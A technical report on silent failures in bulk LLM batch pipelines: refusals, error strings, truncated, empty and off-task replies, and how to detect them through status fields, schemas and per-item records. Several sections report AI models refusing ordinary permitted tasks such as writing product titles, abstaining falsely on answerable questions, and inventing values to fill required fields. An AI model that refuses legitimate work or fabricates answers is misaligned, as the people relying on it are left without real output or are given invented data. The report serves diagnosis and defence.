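# Detecting silent failures in bulk LLM pipelines: refusals, error messages and off-task replies that pass as valid output

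## How a batch run works and how a failed reply passes as a success

Companies and researchers use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to process long lists of inputs. A model may label a hundred thousand comments, translate a catalogue or write a title for every product in a shop. In a job like this, called a *batch run*, a program sends the same instructions with each input and stores whatever comes back. An *item* is one input together with its request and its reply. Sometimes the model does not do the task. It may decline, return nothing or answer a question that it should have translated. When the program records such a reply as a success, the item is a *silent failure*.

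The best-known case dates from January 2024, when Amazon's site listed a brown dresser under a name that began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request" and gave OpenAI's use policy as the reason. A second sentence in the name, about being helpful, ended in "users-Brown" because the colour had been joined to the last word. Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, found similar text on a bamboo lounger, a recliner and a hose, and a set of outdoor chairs whose description listed uses "such [task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]". Kyle Orland, in an Ars Technica report that Low (2024) reposted in *Amazon's "Lazy" Use of OpenAI Leading To Increased User Inability*, found such messages on products ranging from lawn chairs to Chinese religious tracts, but only on a small handful in all. Amazon said that it had removed those listings, but a reporter's search a week later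 found others, according to The Washington Post's *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024).

The names suggest how the chain worked. A thread on the forum MetaFilter, *I cannot post this link it goes against OpenAI Use Policy* (2024), collected several in full. One begins with a brand, "haillusty", continues with the refusal and ends in "-Gray(78.8 Table Length)". Software probably joined a brand, a model-written title and a variant. Another name is a refusal to "analyze or generate new product titles", so the prompt probably supplied an old title and asked for a new one. One commenter guessed that the sellers didn't read English, which would explain why nobody noticed the refusals.

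*Sorry I cannot fulfill this request*, an article in ChannelX, a trade publication for online sellers, also describes sellers generating thousands of titles at once and publishing them unchecked. It reports one title containing a refusal in an eBay shop with 360,000 listings. A search for that one conspicuous phrase would have missed any other failures in the shop.

Most of these names were almost certainly ordinary replies in which the model had written an apology instead of a title, though press reports called them error messages. The sellers' software detected no error.

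### One item, from template to shop

A shop might have a model write titles for 100,000 product listings. The job starts from a prompt template, which contains an instruction to write a title and gaps for the brand, material and colour. For each listing, the program fills the gaps from the shop's records. If a record is blank, the prompt contains no product details for the model to use. That may be how Amazon came to list a product whose title, as quoted by The Washington Post, included the words "I cannot complete this task without the initial input".

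The program sends the filled template as a request to the provider's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. The request also names the model and limits the reply's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The program can send requests one by one, or upload them all in a file and collect the results later. In OpenAI's batch service, each successful request produces one line in an output file, with an identifier that links the reply to its input. Failed requests go to a separate error file.

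Each request returns a response object, and three parts of it matter here. The HTTP status is a standard web code that shows whether the server handled the request. A code of 200 means it did, and codes in the 400s and 500s mean it did not. The *stop reason*, which some providers call the finish reason, shows why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives "end_turn" as the usual value, for a reply that came to its natural end, and "max_tokens" for one that reached the token limit. The content is the text of the reply. A status of 200 and a stop reason of "end_turn" together show that the model finished a reply, but the reply may still not be a product title.

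Next, a parser extracts the text from the response object, and most of the useful information can be lost in this step. One code sample in Anthropic's guide assembles a long reply from several requests. It takes the first text block from each response, or an empty string if there is none, and checks the stop reason only to see whether the reply hit the token limit. The function therefore returns an empty string for a refusal without content, with no trace of the refusal, although the same guide tells developers to always check the stop reason.

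The program then writes the string into the title column of a database and marks the item as done. The database stores a refusal the same way it stores a real title, so the software that builds the listings puts the brand in front of either one and the colour behind, and publishes the result. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread compared this to a lobby screen that displays a web page of the day's events, where the screen will sooner or later show a browser error and keep showing it until someone notices.

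Ordinary monitoring does not help much. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call a failure "loud" if standard monitoring detects it, for example as a server error or a crash, and "silent" if it returns status 200 and passes every health check while the task itself fails. They conclude that silent failures do the most operational damage. Refusals fit the definition of silent, but the catalogue contains none. It has only five faults, two of them silent, and both of those arose in the software around the model while the model worked correctly. The scheme also covers model behaviour, but Pandey and Singh had no case of it documented well enough to enter.

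### The kinds of failure

A request can be refused in two ways. A *classifier refusal* comes from a safety filter that the provider runs on the exchange. It arrives with status 200 and the stop reason "refusal", and in a batch the provider returns the item as "succeeded", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has an empty content list and zero output tokens. If the filter stops a reply midway, part of it may remain, and the program should discard it.

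A *model-written refusal* is one that the model writes as ordinary text, with no response field to mark it. The name of the Amazon dresser was almost certainly one. These refusals are not always about safety, since the model may write that it lacks an ability or that the input is missing. A program can find classifier refusals by reading one field, but it has to examine the text to find model-written ones. It can search for a list of telltale phrases (*string matching*), use a small model trained to recognise refusals (a *refusal classifier*), or prompt a general language model to label the reply (an *LLM judge*).

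An *error string* is an error message stored where the answer belongs. It can come from the provider, the pipeline's own code or a gateway, which is a service that passes requests on to several providers. Typically, a programmer writes code that catches a failed call and returns the error text so that the run can continue, which turns a visible failure into a silent one. Notices meant to help the reader can also end up in the data. A sample function in Anthropic's guide adds "[Response truncated due to max_tokens limit]" to a reply that reached the token limit. The notice is useful in a chat window but doesn't belong in a column of product titles.

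*Empty and truncated replies* are simpler. A truncated reply ends at the token limit, and its stop reason shows this. An empty reply may have a normal stop reason. For example, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and the stop reason "end_turn", most often after receiving the result of a tool such as a calculator.

An *off-task reply* is fluent text that does something other than the requested task. For example, a model asked to translate the sentence "How do I reset my password?" may explain how to reset a password. The chair descriptions containing "[task 1]" are also off-task replies, because the model wrote a template for a description.

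*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports a related measurement for text labelling, where every reply must be one of a few permitted labels. It gives the average share of replies that fitted no valid label, for 18 models on a range of tasks. Most of the shares were at or near zero. But Gemma-3-1b-it, a very small model from Google, reached 34.4% on a task about fake news, and the much larger Gemma-3-27b-it reached 7.0% and 7.6% on two tasks about politeness, where the small model had almost no invalid replies. A model's good record on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. These failures were also easy to count because each reply could be checked against the list of labels, and no such list exists for product titles.

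In a *self-referential reply*, the model refers to itself, its instructions or the conversation. The name of the Amazon hose included the question "Is there anything else I can assist you with", and similar chatbot phrases have appeared in journal articles. Such a reply can also contain good work, as when a usable title comes with an offer to write a shorter one.

The last kind is a *reply from a different model* than the one requested. Providers and gateways can pass a request to a *fallback model*, a second model that answers when the first one declines. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a gateway that also switches when the first model is down or over its rate limit (the cap on requests in a given time). The reply may be excellent, and it counts as a failure only when the choice of model matters, for instance because the shop tested its prompt on one model or a researcher is reporting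 that model's results.

Anthropic's API reports which model answered, so a program can check this. Doing so depends on how open the provider is. In June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make visible some previously hidden safeguards in its model Fable 5, and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

A programmer in a hurry tends to check that the status is 200 and that the text is not empty, is valid JSON (a common format for data with named fields), and has a plausible length. The table applies these four checks to a pipeline in which the model should return a JSON object with one field, the title.

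| Failure | Status 200 | Non-empty text | Valid JSON | Plausible length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier refusal | Passes | Fails, unless partial text remains | Fails | Usually fails |
| Model-written refusal | Passes | Passes | Passes inside the title field; fails as bare text | Passes |
| Error string | Passes, or does not apply if the pipeline's own code wrote the string | Passes | Varies: some error messages are JSON | Usually passes |
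| Empty reply | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Truncated reply | Passes | Usually passes | Usually fails, for want of a closing bracket | Often passes |
| Off-task reply | Passes | Passes | Passes inside the title field; fails as bare text | Often passes |
| Self-referential reply | Passes | Passes | Passes inside the title field; fails as bare text | Passes if the remark is short |
| Reply from a different model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

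A failed reply can pass the JSON check, even though providers can now force replies to follow a *schema*, a formal description of the fields and permitted values that an output must have. OpenAI says *Structured Outputs* does this and also lets programs detect safety-based refusals. But a schema that requires the title to be a string accepts any string, so a model with no product to describe can put a message about the missing product in the title field.

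Length is a poor guide for titles as well. The first sentence of the dresser's name has 77 characters, about as many as a real title might have. Length is somewhat more useful for longer outputs. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had an LLM judge label 4.2 million stored replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replies that didn't provide what was requested averaged 216 characters, compared with 504 for the rest.

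### Wrong answers, and how common silent failures are

A title that calls a pine dresser oak is bad, but it still attempts the task. Such factual errors need other methods and are outside the scope of this report. Glass and Miron make the same distinction. Their judge had to accept any reply that attempts the request, "even if the answer is wrong or low-quality". Requests that nobody could fulfil, such as a question about a passage that does not contain the answer, are harder to classify. Glass and Miron count "not enough information" as doing the task if it is a permitted answer, and as a failure otherwise. Anyone who runs a pipeline has to make the same decision, preferably before the run.

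By that standard, the judge flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the replies in each pass. Only 1.28% were flagged in all five passes, so more than half of the replies flagged in any one pass were missed in at least one other. The share also varied by task, with 2.06% in a group of reading-comprehension tasks and 0.14% in a group where the model reasoned step by step. These figures show that a rate of one or two in a hundred is realistic, but they can't predict the rate in another run because the replies came from older models answering a particular mixture of questions, many of them unanswerable.

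A more widely repeated figure, that 1 in 20 AI requests fails, comes from a press release by Datadog (2026), a company that sells monitoring software. The underlying report, *State of AI Engineering*, counted only the model calls among Datadog's customers that reported an error. These made up 5% of calls in February 2026, 60% of them due to exceeded rate limits, and 2% in March. A call that returns an apology instead of an answer, with status 200, would count as a success.

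### The running example

Suppose that in the hypothetical shop, after some retries, all 100,000 items have a reply that passes the status checks, but 2,000 of these replies are refusals written by the model. The run's records show a 100% success rate, although the true rate is 98%. Reading a few replies may not reveal the problem either. Someone who reads 50 at random has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing no refusals.

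The shop now adds string matching, which flags 1,500 replies. Of these, 1,200 are refusals and 300 are good titles, perhaps for greeting cards printed with "I'm sorry". *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real failures, here 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the check flags, here 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. The *residual failure rate* is the share of failures among the items that passed every check. The other 800 refusals are among the 98,500 replies that passed, so the rate here is about 0.8%.

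Raising one of the two measures usually lowers the other. A longer list of phrases will catch more refusals but also wrongly flag more greeting cards. Low precision costs money because the shop pays to redo or inspect good titles, and low recall leaves refusals in the shop's listings. Plain accuracy, the share of all items that a check labels correctly, is nearly useless when failures are rare. A check that never flags anything would label about 98% of the shop's titles correctly. Glass and Miron leave accuracy out of their comparison of detectors for this reason, since calling every reply compliant would score 98.7% against their labels.

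In a real run, nobody knows the 2,000 figure. The shop can calculate precision by reading its 1,500 flagged replies, which takes an afternoon or two. Recall and the residual failure rate depend on refusals among the many replies that no check flagged. To estimate how many there are, the shop has to read a random sample of the unflagged replies, or plant *seeded items*, inputs whose correct outcome it already knows, and see how the pipeline handles them.

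## Designing the output format and error handling so that failures stay visible

Many silent failures are visible at first. The provider returns an error or a cut-off reply, and the pipeline's own code turns it into something that looks like an answer. The output format can also cause failures, because a model required to fill in a field may make up an answer that it would have declined to give in free text. Whoever runs the pipeline controls both the code and the format, so these failures are among the easiest to prevent.

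### How code turns errors into answers

An error string often comes from an exception handler, the code that runs when a call fails. If the shop's handler returns the error message as the title, the next step can't distinguish "Error 429: Too Many Requests" from a real title like "Pine Dresser, 6 Drawers".

When another model reads an error message as data, it can build a false story around it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. One nightly job used a model to pick out signals from about 290 notes, then used a model again to look for themes across those signals. A malformed character cut one request short, and the call failed. The logging function printed the error to the same output stream that the script captured as the model's answer, so the cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: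 Bad JSON". The model in the second step treated these lines as signals and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), which the system sent to its user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate stream.

A handler that returns null, the usual marker for a missing value, loses even more information because it discards the error text. In *Rate Limits, Retries, and the Hidden Accuracy Killer in LLM Pipelines*, Thomas traces one such error through Koji, a tool that extracts data from documents such as invoices and insurance policies. OpenAI's API rejected some requests with the code 429 because Koji had exceeded its rate limit. Koji's code treated the rejection as final and returned an empty result. The next step stored a null for each field with the label "not_found", and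 the benchmark counted each null as a field that the model had missed.

Finding the cause took weeks. Four runs over the same 653 documents, with the same model and code, gave accuracies from 88.8% to 94.5%, and Thomas first blamed random variation in the model's replies. But documents that failed in the full run succeeded when processed alone, and the failures clustered in the middle of a run. The extraction service had logged the 429 errors all along, but the results contained only "not_found". In the worst run, Koji got 23 of 383 fields right on a set of company filings. After Thomas made the code retry rejected requests up to three times, with longer pauses each time, accuracy on those filings rose from 93.7% to 99.2%.

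Empty results cause the same confusion wherever "nothing" is a legitimate finding. A program that looks for safety problems may get an empty list because the product has none or because the model returned an empty object. A test such as "if there is a result, report it" treats the two cases alike. The same mistake occurred in ordinary software in Wu's longest incident, a backup that failed for 60 days. The operating system had blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the pipeline recorded that as "normal/empty".

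Retries can also end in an invented value. The program asks again when a reply doesn't parse, and after the last attempt it assigns a default label so that every row has one. *Zero-Shot Text Classification*, a documentation page for a Python library that labels text with language models, describes this as the library's default behavior. A failed item gets a random label, weighted by how common each label is in the examples. If 70% of the example labels are "positive", a failed item has a 70% chance of becoming "positive". The failures then bias the totals and are hard to spot in them.

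Researchers also substitute default values for failed outputs. In *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, an LLM judge compares two answers. If its output is invalid twice, the code records a tie, worth half a win to each side. The code in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), an experiment in which models repeatedly revise their estimates, reuses a model's previous estimate when its request keeps failing. But that paper also reports how often this happened, including one trial where the share was 37.87%. Without such a count, or a marker on each default value, readers can't judge whether to trust the results.

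### Two outages with no errors in the logs

*When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes an outage at Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. One Sunday its daily scan scored a couple of dozen items and rated none of them relevant, which was a plausible result. But the model's reply had reached the token limit and stopped in the middle of a string. The parser's repair function for broken JSON then collected every name and value it could find, at any depth, into one flat object. The program needed an object with one entry per request, each containing that request's results. The flat object's entries came from the inner level instead, so the program matched none of them to a request and gave every item a score of zero.

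The dashboard showed zero relevant items and a normal cost, and no log recorded the truncation, the repair or the unexpected names. Within three days, two other parts of the program had failed in the same way. The developer estimates that logging "scored 0 of N items, response shape unexpected" would have turned a four-day outage into a four-minute fix. The post recommends that the parser return nothing, or only the complete outer part, when a reply breaks off. It also recommends that the code using the result check that the names are request identifiers before assigning any zeros. Checking the stop reason would have caught the truncation even earlier.

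The second outage hit a security system that uses a language model to triage alerts and posts a card about each one to a team chat room. *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* (a SOC is a security operations centre) recounts that the computer running the main model failed and the software switched to a backup model, as intended. Every request to the backup returned status 200. The system needed a structured verdict with a disposition of "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", but the backup returned an object with neither a disposition nor reasoning. The code posted a card only if the disposition was non-empty, so it posted nothing.

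The logs showed that the system had processed each alert to the end and that its last message to the chat service had succeeded. They recorded neither an error nor the fact that the verdicts were blank. After most of an hour, a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. The developer spent another twenty minutes examining the chat connection before checking whether the main model was running. The published code makes all four fields of a verdict mandatory, so ordinary validation should have rejected an empty object, and why it didn't remains unexplained.

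The repaired code raises an error naming the model and the alert whenever the disposition or the reasoning is missing. The developer also added a seeded item, an artificial alert that runs through the whole system on a schedule and must produce a card within a few minutes. Counting verdicts would also have helped. Even a harmless alert should produce the verdict "benign", so having fewer verdicts than alerts indicates a failure. Loud Camel's scan had no such safeguard, because zero was both a real score and the default.

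### Keeping the cause of an error

A course page from Aalto University, *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, distinguishes between a request that fails, a provider response with an unexpected structure, and content that doesn't meet the application's needs. These call for different remedies, so a handler should record which one occurred. It should also keep the original error message. For two days, Wu's system reported "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" for a job that had failed because a provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response gave the reason, but three layers of software each passed on less of it, and the final alert contained nothing anyone could act on.

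Error handling needs its own tests because it rarely runs during development. Thomas's trial runs of 20 documents, for example, never reached the rate limit. The exercise in Aalto University's course feeds the program a fixed sequence of fake responses (an HTTP failure, a malformed output and a valid one), so the programmer can test the retry rules without contacting a provider. Wu deliberately breaks the system to see whether each check fails as it should. One didn't, which revealed that 67 checks had been running empty code, and passing, for months. Even so, Wu estimates that people reading the output found about 70% of the 22 failures. Unit tests found almost none, partly by definition, since any failure they caught never became a silent one.

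### What a schema guarantees

The remedies so far deal with errors that the pipeline's code received and then hid. A schema can also create a failure when no error has occurred. Providers enforce schemas through *constrained decoding*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every next token, and the software removes the tokens that would break the schema before choosing one from the rest.

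Requiring a schema works well for preventing format errors. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of LLM judges, found that about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts could not be parsed, while almost none failed under a schema. That judge had an unusually small reasoning allowance, so the 24% overstates the problem in normal use.

The effect on content is much smaller. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scored 21 models on extracting data as JSON. All of them passed its JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. For three models, the researchers also compared stating the schema in the prompt with having the provider enforce it. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Even with enforcement, some replies failed the JSON check, and for GPT-5.4 the pass rate fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

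OpenAI acknowledges in its guide to the feature that the model can make up values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to the task. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence for such inputs. That works only if the schema allows an empty value or a sentence, and many schemas don't.

### An unreadable document becomes "low risk"

Suppose the shop receives a safety test report for each of 20,000 products and asks a model to rate the risk. The schema has one field, "risk", which must be "low", "medium" or "high". For 300 products the scan is blank, so the prompt contains the instructions but no report.

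When the model reaches the value in the JSON object, it might, without the schema, give a probability of 90% to words such as "unreadable", 6% to "low", 3% to "medium" and 1% to "high". The schema allows only the three labels, so their probabilities are scaled up to 60%, 30% and 10%. If the program always takes the most likely token, all 300 blank reports come out as "low". The shop sends only medium and high ratings to a safety specialist, so nobody looks at these products again. Every reply is valid JSON with a permitted label and a normal stop reason.

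A better schema separates whether the model could do the task from the rating itself.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| status | "answered", "unreadable", "wrong_document" or "risk_not_stated" |
| reason | A short string |
| risk | "low", "medium", "high" or null |

For a blank scan, the model can now return the status "unreadable", the reason "The report contains no text" and a null rating. The prompt should say when to use each status. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), an experiment with small models, uses a similar format, with a "decision" field containing either "answer" or "abstain" and a separate field for the answer.

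OpenAI requires the model to fill every field, so an optional rating must allow null. In one example in OpenAI's guide, a field's type allows null but its list of permitted values doesn't include it. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both rules, so it is safer to add null to the list as well. OpenAI's models also write fields in the order the schema lists them, so putting the status first makes the model indicate whether it can answer before it writes a rating.

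The three fields can still contradict each other, for instance when the status is "unreadable" but the rating is "low". The program should accept a rating only when the status is "answered", and a null only when the status is one of the others. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) argues for continuing to validate replies after switching to constrained decoding, partly because fields need to be checked against each other and partly because implementations support different schema features. OpenAI's guide offers a partial alternative, which is to let a field inside the object take one of several complete forms. A schema can then define one form with a rating and another with only a reason.

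The shop should also test for blank reports before it calls the model, because a few lines of code can find them with certainty and at no cost. The status field is for cases that code can't recognise, such as a page of garbled characters or a warranty card filed in the wrong place.

### Whether models use the option

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of such an option directly. Thirteen models received social media posts that showed counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in prose, in JSON that permitted "insufficient_evidence" or null in every field, or in JSON that required a concrete answer. Because the models had seen no replies, any description of the reaction was invented. The table shows how often each model invented one, as a percentage, usually out of 40 trials.

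| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (broke the format in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (broke the format every time) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100 | 92–100 | 100 |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to make things up. GPT-5.5's results strongly support this, but most of the other models' results add little. Sonnet and nearly all the open models also invented reactions in prose, so the format could make little difference, and Haiku stopped inventing them when the schema gave it no way to decline. The table does show that a way to decline can stop a model from inventing reactions if it already recognises that evidence is missing, but does little if it doesn't. When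 Usman enforced the schema by constrained decoding on five open models, none of them declined in any of the three fields that described the reaction, in 40 trials each.

A second test used 20 support tickets in which the customer's call had never been transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled a required sentiment label with an invented value every time. The customer quotation field accepted any string, and GPT-5.5 never invented a quotation there, instead writing notes such as "no quote available". Adding a way to decline is therefore most urgent for fields with a fixed list of labels, although a note in a free-text field is also a silent failure if the program stores it as a quotation. The three Claude models invented nothing on these tickets, including Sonnet, which had invented values in 90% of trials with the social media posts. Opus returned a JSON object of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data"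 and a reason, similar to the schema proposed above.

An instruction in the prompt is a weak substitute. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut invented answers in prose replies from 39% to 4%. When the schema required an answer, it made no difference for four of the six models, though each model had only ten trials.

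### The case against a "cannot answer" option

Models given an "Unknown" option may choose it when they could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a statement to label true or false. Every statement had a definite answer, but adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. A meaningless option such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's explanation was that the word served "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

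Ling and colleagues then retested the models on the problems they had marked "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered these problems the first time. But guessing gets 50% right on true-or-false questions, so if the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66). The main results can also be read more favourably to the option. Before the option was added, the models answered every problem and were right about 79% of the time. Afterwards they answered about 65% of the problems and got roughly 91% of those right. That may be a good trade for a pipeline that can send the remaining problems to a person or a stronger model.

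The size of the effect depends on the task and the model. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four answers changed little. Among instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4, larger models chose "Unknown" less often on the logic problems.

But a model's size and quality don't determine whether it abstains when it should. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions they wrote from research on the Arctic. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". One version of each question contained the correct answer, and another replaced it with a false one. With the correct answer present, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, while Claude Fable 5.1 abstained 36.1% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average,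 and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra.

Wilcox and colleagues use "false abstention" for cases where a model declines to answer even though the right answer is on the list. Some of these abstentions were probably reasonable, since the models had to know specific findings without seeing the papers, and no expert had checked the questions. A model that rates a safety report can read the report, so its abstention rate may differ. But in both tasks, changing the model can move the share of declined items from almost nothing to more than half, with the same prompt and inputs.

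Making models more cautious about faults can reduce their accuracy when nothing is wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) had models report counts from APIs that sometimes failed silently. Without protection, three frontier models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of the faulty runs. When the models had to run a check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on fault-free runs dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. With a warning from the surrounding software, accuracy on fault-free runs was 71.8%, or 78.7% if the models were also allowed to abstain. The paper's system, SilentGuard, left at most 1.4% of answers wrong in the faulty runs, with 98.1% accuracy on the others. Where software can detect a fault reliably, it is better to put the check there than to rely on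 the model's judgement.

The option to decline is still worth having for the shop. If the model wrongly declines 5% of the 19,700 readable reports, someone has to look at 985 reports again, but the program lists which ones. Without the option, 300 products have a "low" rating with no evidence behind it, and the shop has no list of them. The tradeoff would change if the model declined half the reports. The shop can test this beforehand on a few hundred reports it knows are readable and some blank and misfiled ones, counting how many of the readable reports the model declines and how many of the others it rates. Specific statuses help because someone can check "unreadable" by opening the report, whereas "unknown" gives them nothing to check.

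### A record for each item

The program should store what happened during the call separately from the model's answer. The table shows how the shop might record four reports. A carelessly designed pipeline could have rated all four "low".

| Field | Readable report | Blank scan | Rate limit, retries used up | Truncated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response | Full response | Full response | Error message | Full response |
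| HTTP status | 200 | 200 | 429 | 200 |
| Stop reason | end_turn | end_turn | None | max_tokens |
| Model requested | Name | Name | Name | Name |
| Model that answered | Name | Name | None | Name |
| Parsing | Valid | Valid | Not attempted | Invalid |
| Model's status | answered | unreadable | None | None |
| Model's reason | Text | Text | None | None |
| Risk | low | null | None | None |

"None" means that the program has no value to store, while null is an answer from the model. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, also distinguishes a field that the model set to null from one that is absent from its output. If a database column can't represent both "None" and null, the parsing and status fields preserve the difference.

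The raw response is worth keeping, even though it takes up the most space. In Verma's study, nine models made 3,997 attempts to follow a schema given in the prompt, and 681 failed because the model had wrapped its JSON in the marks used to display code. Removing the marks made only 48.0% of these valid. The rest had another fault, usually a field that was too long, that was missing from the original error message. Verma also found a mistake in the program that sorted the failures into categories, and could correct every label without calling a model again because the raw replies had been saved.

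When a parser can't read a reply, the pipeline should record that failure. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures whether LLM judges give the same verdict when the prompt is reworded, stores each outcome as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output, and never assigns malformed output to the nearest label. If a refusal counted as another label, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score for consistency. A pipeline with several ways of extracting an answer should also record which one it used. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) does this for every row, so users can separate answers that a simple pattern could extract from those that needed a second model to interpret them.

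The program that uses the ratings should read the risk field only when the HTTP status is 200, parsing succeeded and the model's status is "answered". It should count all other responses and report the count at the end of the run. The evaluation tool from Databricks, a data-processing software company, prints the number of rows with judge errors out of the total. In Thomas's worst run, a similar line would have shown rejected requests that were recorded as "not_found" in the results.

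## Checking status fields, batch files and stored error messages

A program can sort every item by its response fields before anyone reads a reply. The fields show classifier refusals, truncated replies and most replies from a different model, and checking them takes almost no work. The program needs to match each reply to its input first, because the fields don't show whether a reply is attached to the wrong input.

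### Matching replies to inputs

OpenAI's *Batch API* warns that the lines of a batch's output file may be in a different order from the requests. In its two-line example, the reply to the second request comes first. Anthropic's *Retrieve Message Batch results* gives the same warning about Anthropic's files.

A small trial may not expose the problem. Suppose the shop pairs replies with products by position, and in a trial of 20 products the order happens to be right. In the full run, request 17 fails and has no line in the output file. Every later title moves up one place, and a bookcase gets the title of a lamp. All the titles are fluent and well formed, so a check of the text alone can't find the mistake.

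Both providers let the program label each request in a field called custom_id, and they return the label with the result. The labels only have to be unique within a batch, but the shop should make them unique across the whole run. OpenAI accepts at most 50,000 requests per batch, so 100,000 products need at least two batches, and numbering the requests in each batch from 1 would give two products the same label. A label made of the stock number and the attempt number avoids this and distinguishes retries from first attempts.

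The program should then go through its list of inputs and look up the result for each one. If it goes through the results instead, it will miss any input that has no result. With OpenAI, each identifier should appear exactly once across the output and error files. When a batch takes more than 24 hours, OpenAI cancels the remaining requests and writes them to the error file with the code "batch_expired". Anthropic gives each result a type of "succeeded", "errored", "canceled" or "expired".

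The status of the whole batch can't replace this count. OpenAI's "completed" means processing has ended, even if some requests failed. "Failed" means the input file didn't pass validation, so no request ran. An "expired" batch may still contain thousands of good replies. Anthropic counts refused items as "succeeded", so a batch in which its filter declined every request could show a 100% success rate. The program should also download OpenAI's files promptly, since by default they expire after 30 days.

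### What each provider reports

Field names differ between providers, and between OpenAI's two main interfaces, Chat Completions and Responses. The table lists the current names.

| Interface | Sign of a refusal or filter | Text in that case | Sign of a truncated reply | Normal end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | stop_reason "refusal" | None, or part of a reply | "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | "end_turn" |
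| OpenAI Chat Completions | Text in the refusal field, or finish_reason "content_filter" | A refusal, or part of a reply | "length" | "stop" |
| OpenAI Responses | Content of type "refusal", or status "incomplete" with the reason "content_filter" | A refusal, or part of a reply | Status "incomplete" with the reason "max_output_tokens" | Status "completed" |
| Google Gemini | A blockReason, or a finishReason such as "SAFETY" | No candidate, or a candidate that may have no content | "MAX_TOKENS" | "STOP" |
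| Amazon Bedrock Converse | stopReason "guardrail_intervened" or "content_filtered" | With a guardrail, the operator's own message or a masked reply | "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | "end_turn" |

None of these fields marks a model-written refusal. An Anthropic billing guide from June 2026 gave such refusals the stop reason "refusal" too, but Anthropic's newer documentation lists them as standard text. The newer version is safer to build a pipeline on, because if it is wrong, the shop has only searched some text unnecessarily.

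When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic also returns a stop_details object, which usually names the policy area. The categories are "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" and "general_harms". The category can be null, so the program should check the stop reason rather than the category to detect a refusal.

The category "reasoning_extraction" is the most likely to ruin an entire batch run, because the prompt usually causes it. Anthropic applies it to requests for the model's internal reasoning, and gives a JSON field called "reasoning" as a common example. A short explanation is still allowed, so the "reason" field proposed earlier for safety reports should be fine. But if a programmer renamed the field "reasoning" and asked the model to record its internal reasoning there, the filter might refuse all 20,000 reports. Anthropic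 charges for these refusals even if they come before any output, and advises changing the prompt because another model is unlikely to help.

Inputs can also trigger a filter. Anthropic says the filters for its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models check everything the model reads, including files. A supplier's pesticide data sheet might therefore cause a refusal even when the instruction only asks for a title.

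OpenAI's refusal field shares features of both kinds of refusal, since the model writes the text and the field marks it as a refusal. OpenAI describes the field as being for refusals on safety grounds, so the refusal field will probably be empty when a model writes "No product details provided" in the title field. OpenAI's sample code for the Responses interface tests for a refusal separately from the status, which suggests that a "completed" response can still contain one.

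Gemini's filters can block the prompt or stop the reply. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response contains no candidates (Google's term for replies), and a separate promptFeedback object gives the reason. Code that takes the first candidate will then crash. If a filter stops the reply, the response contains a candidate, but its content may be empty.

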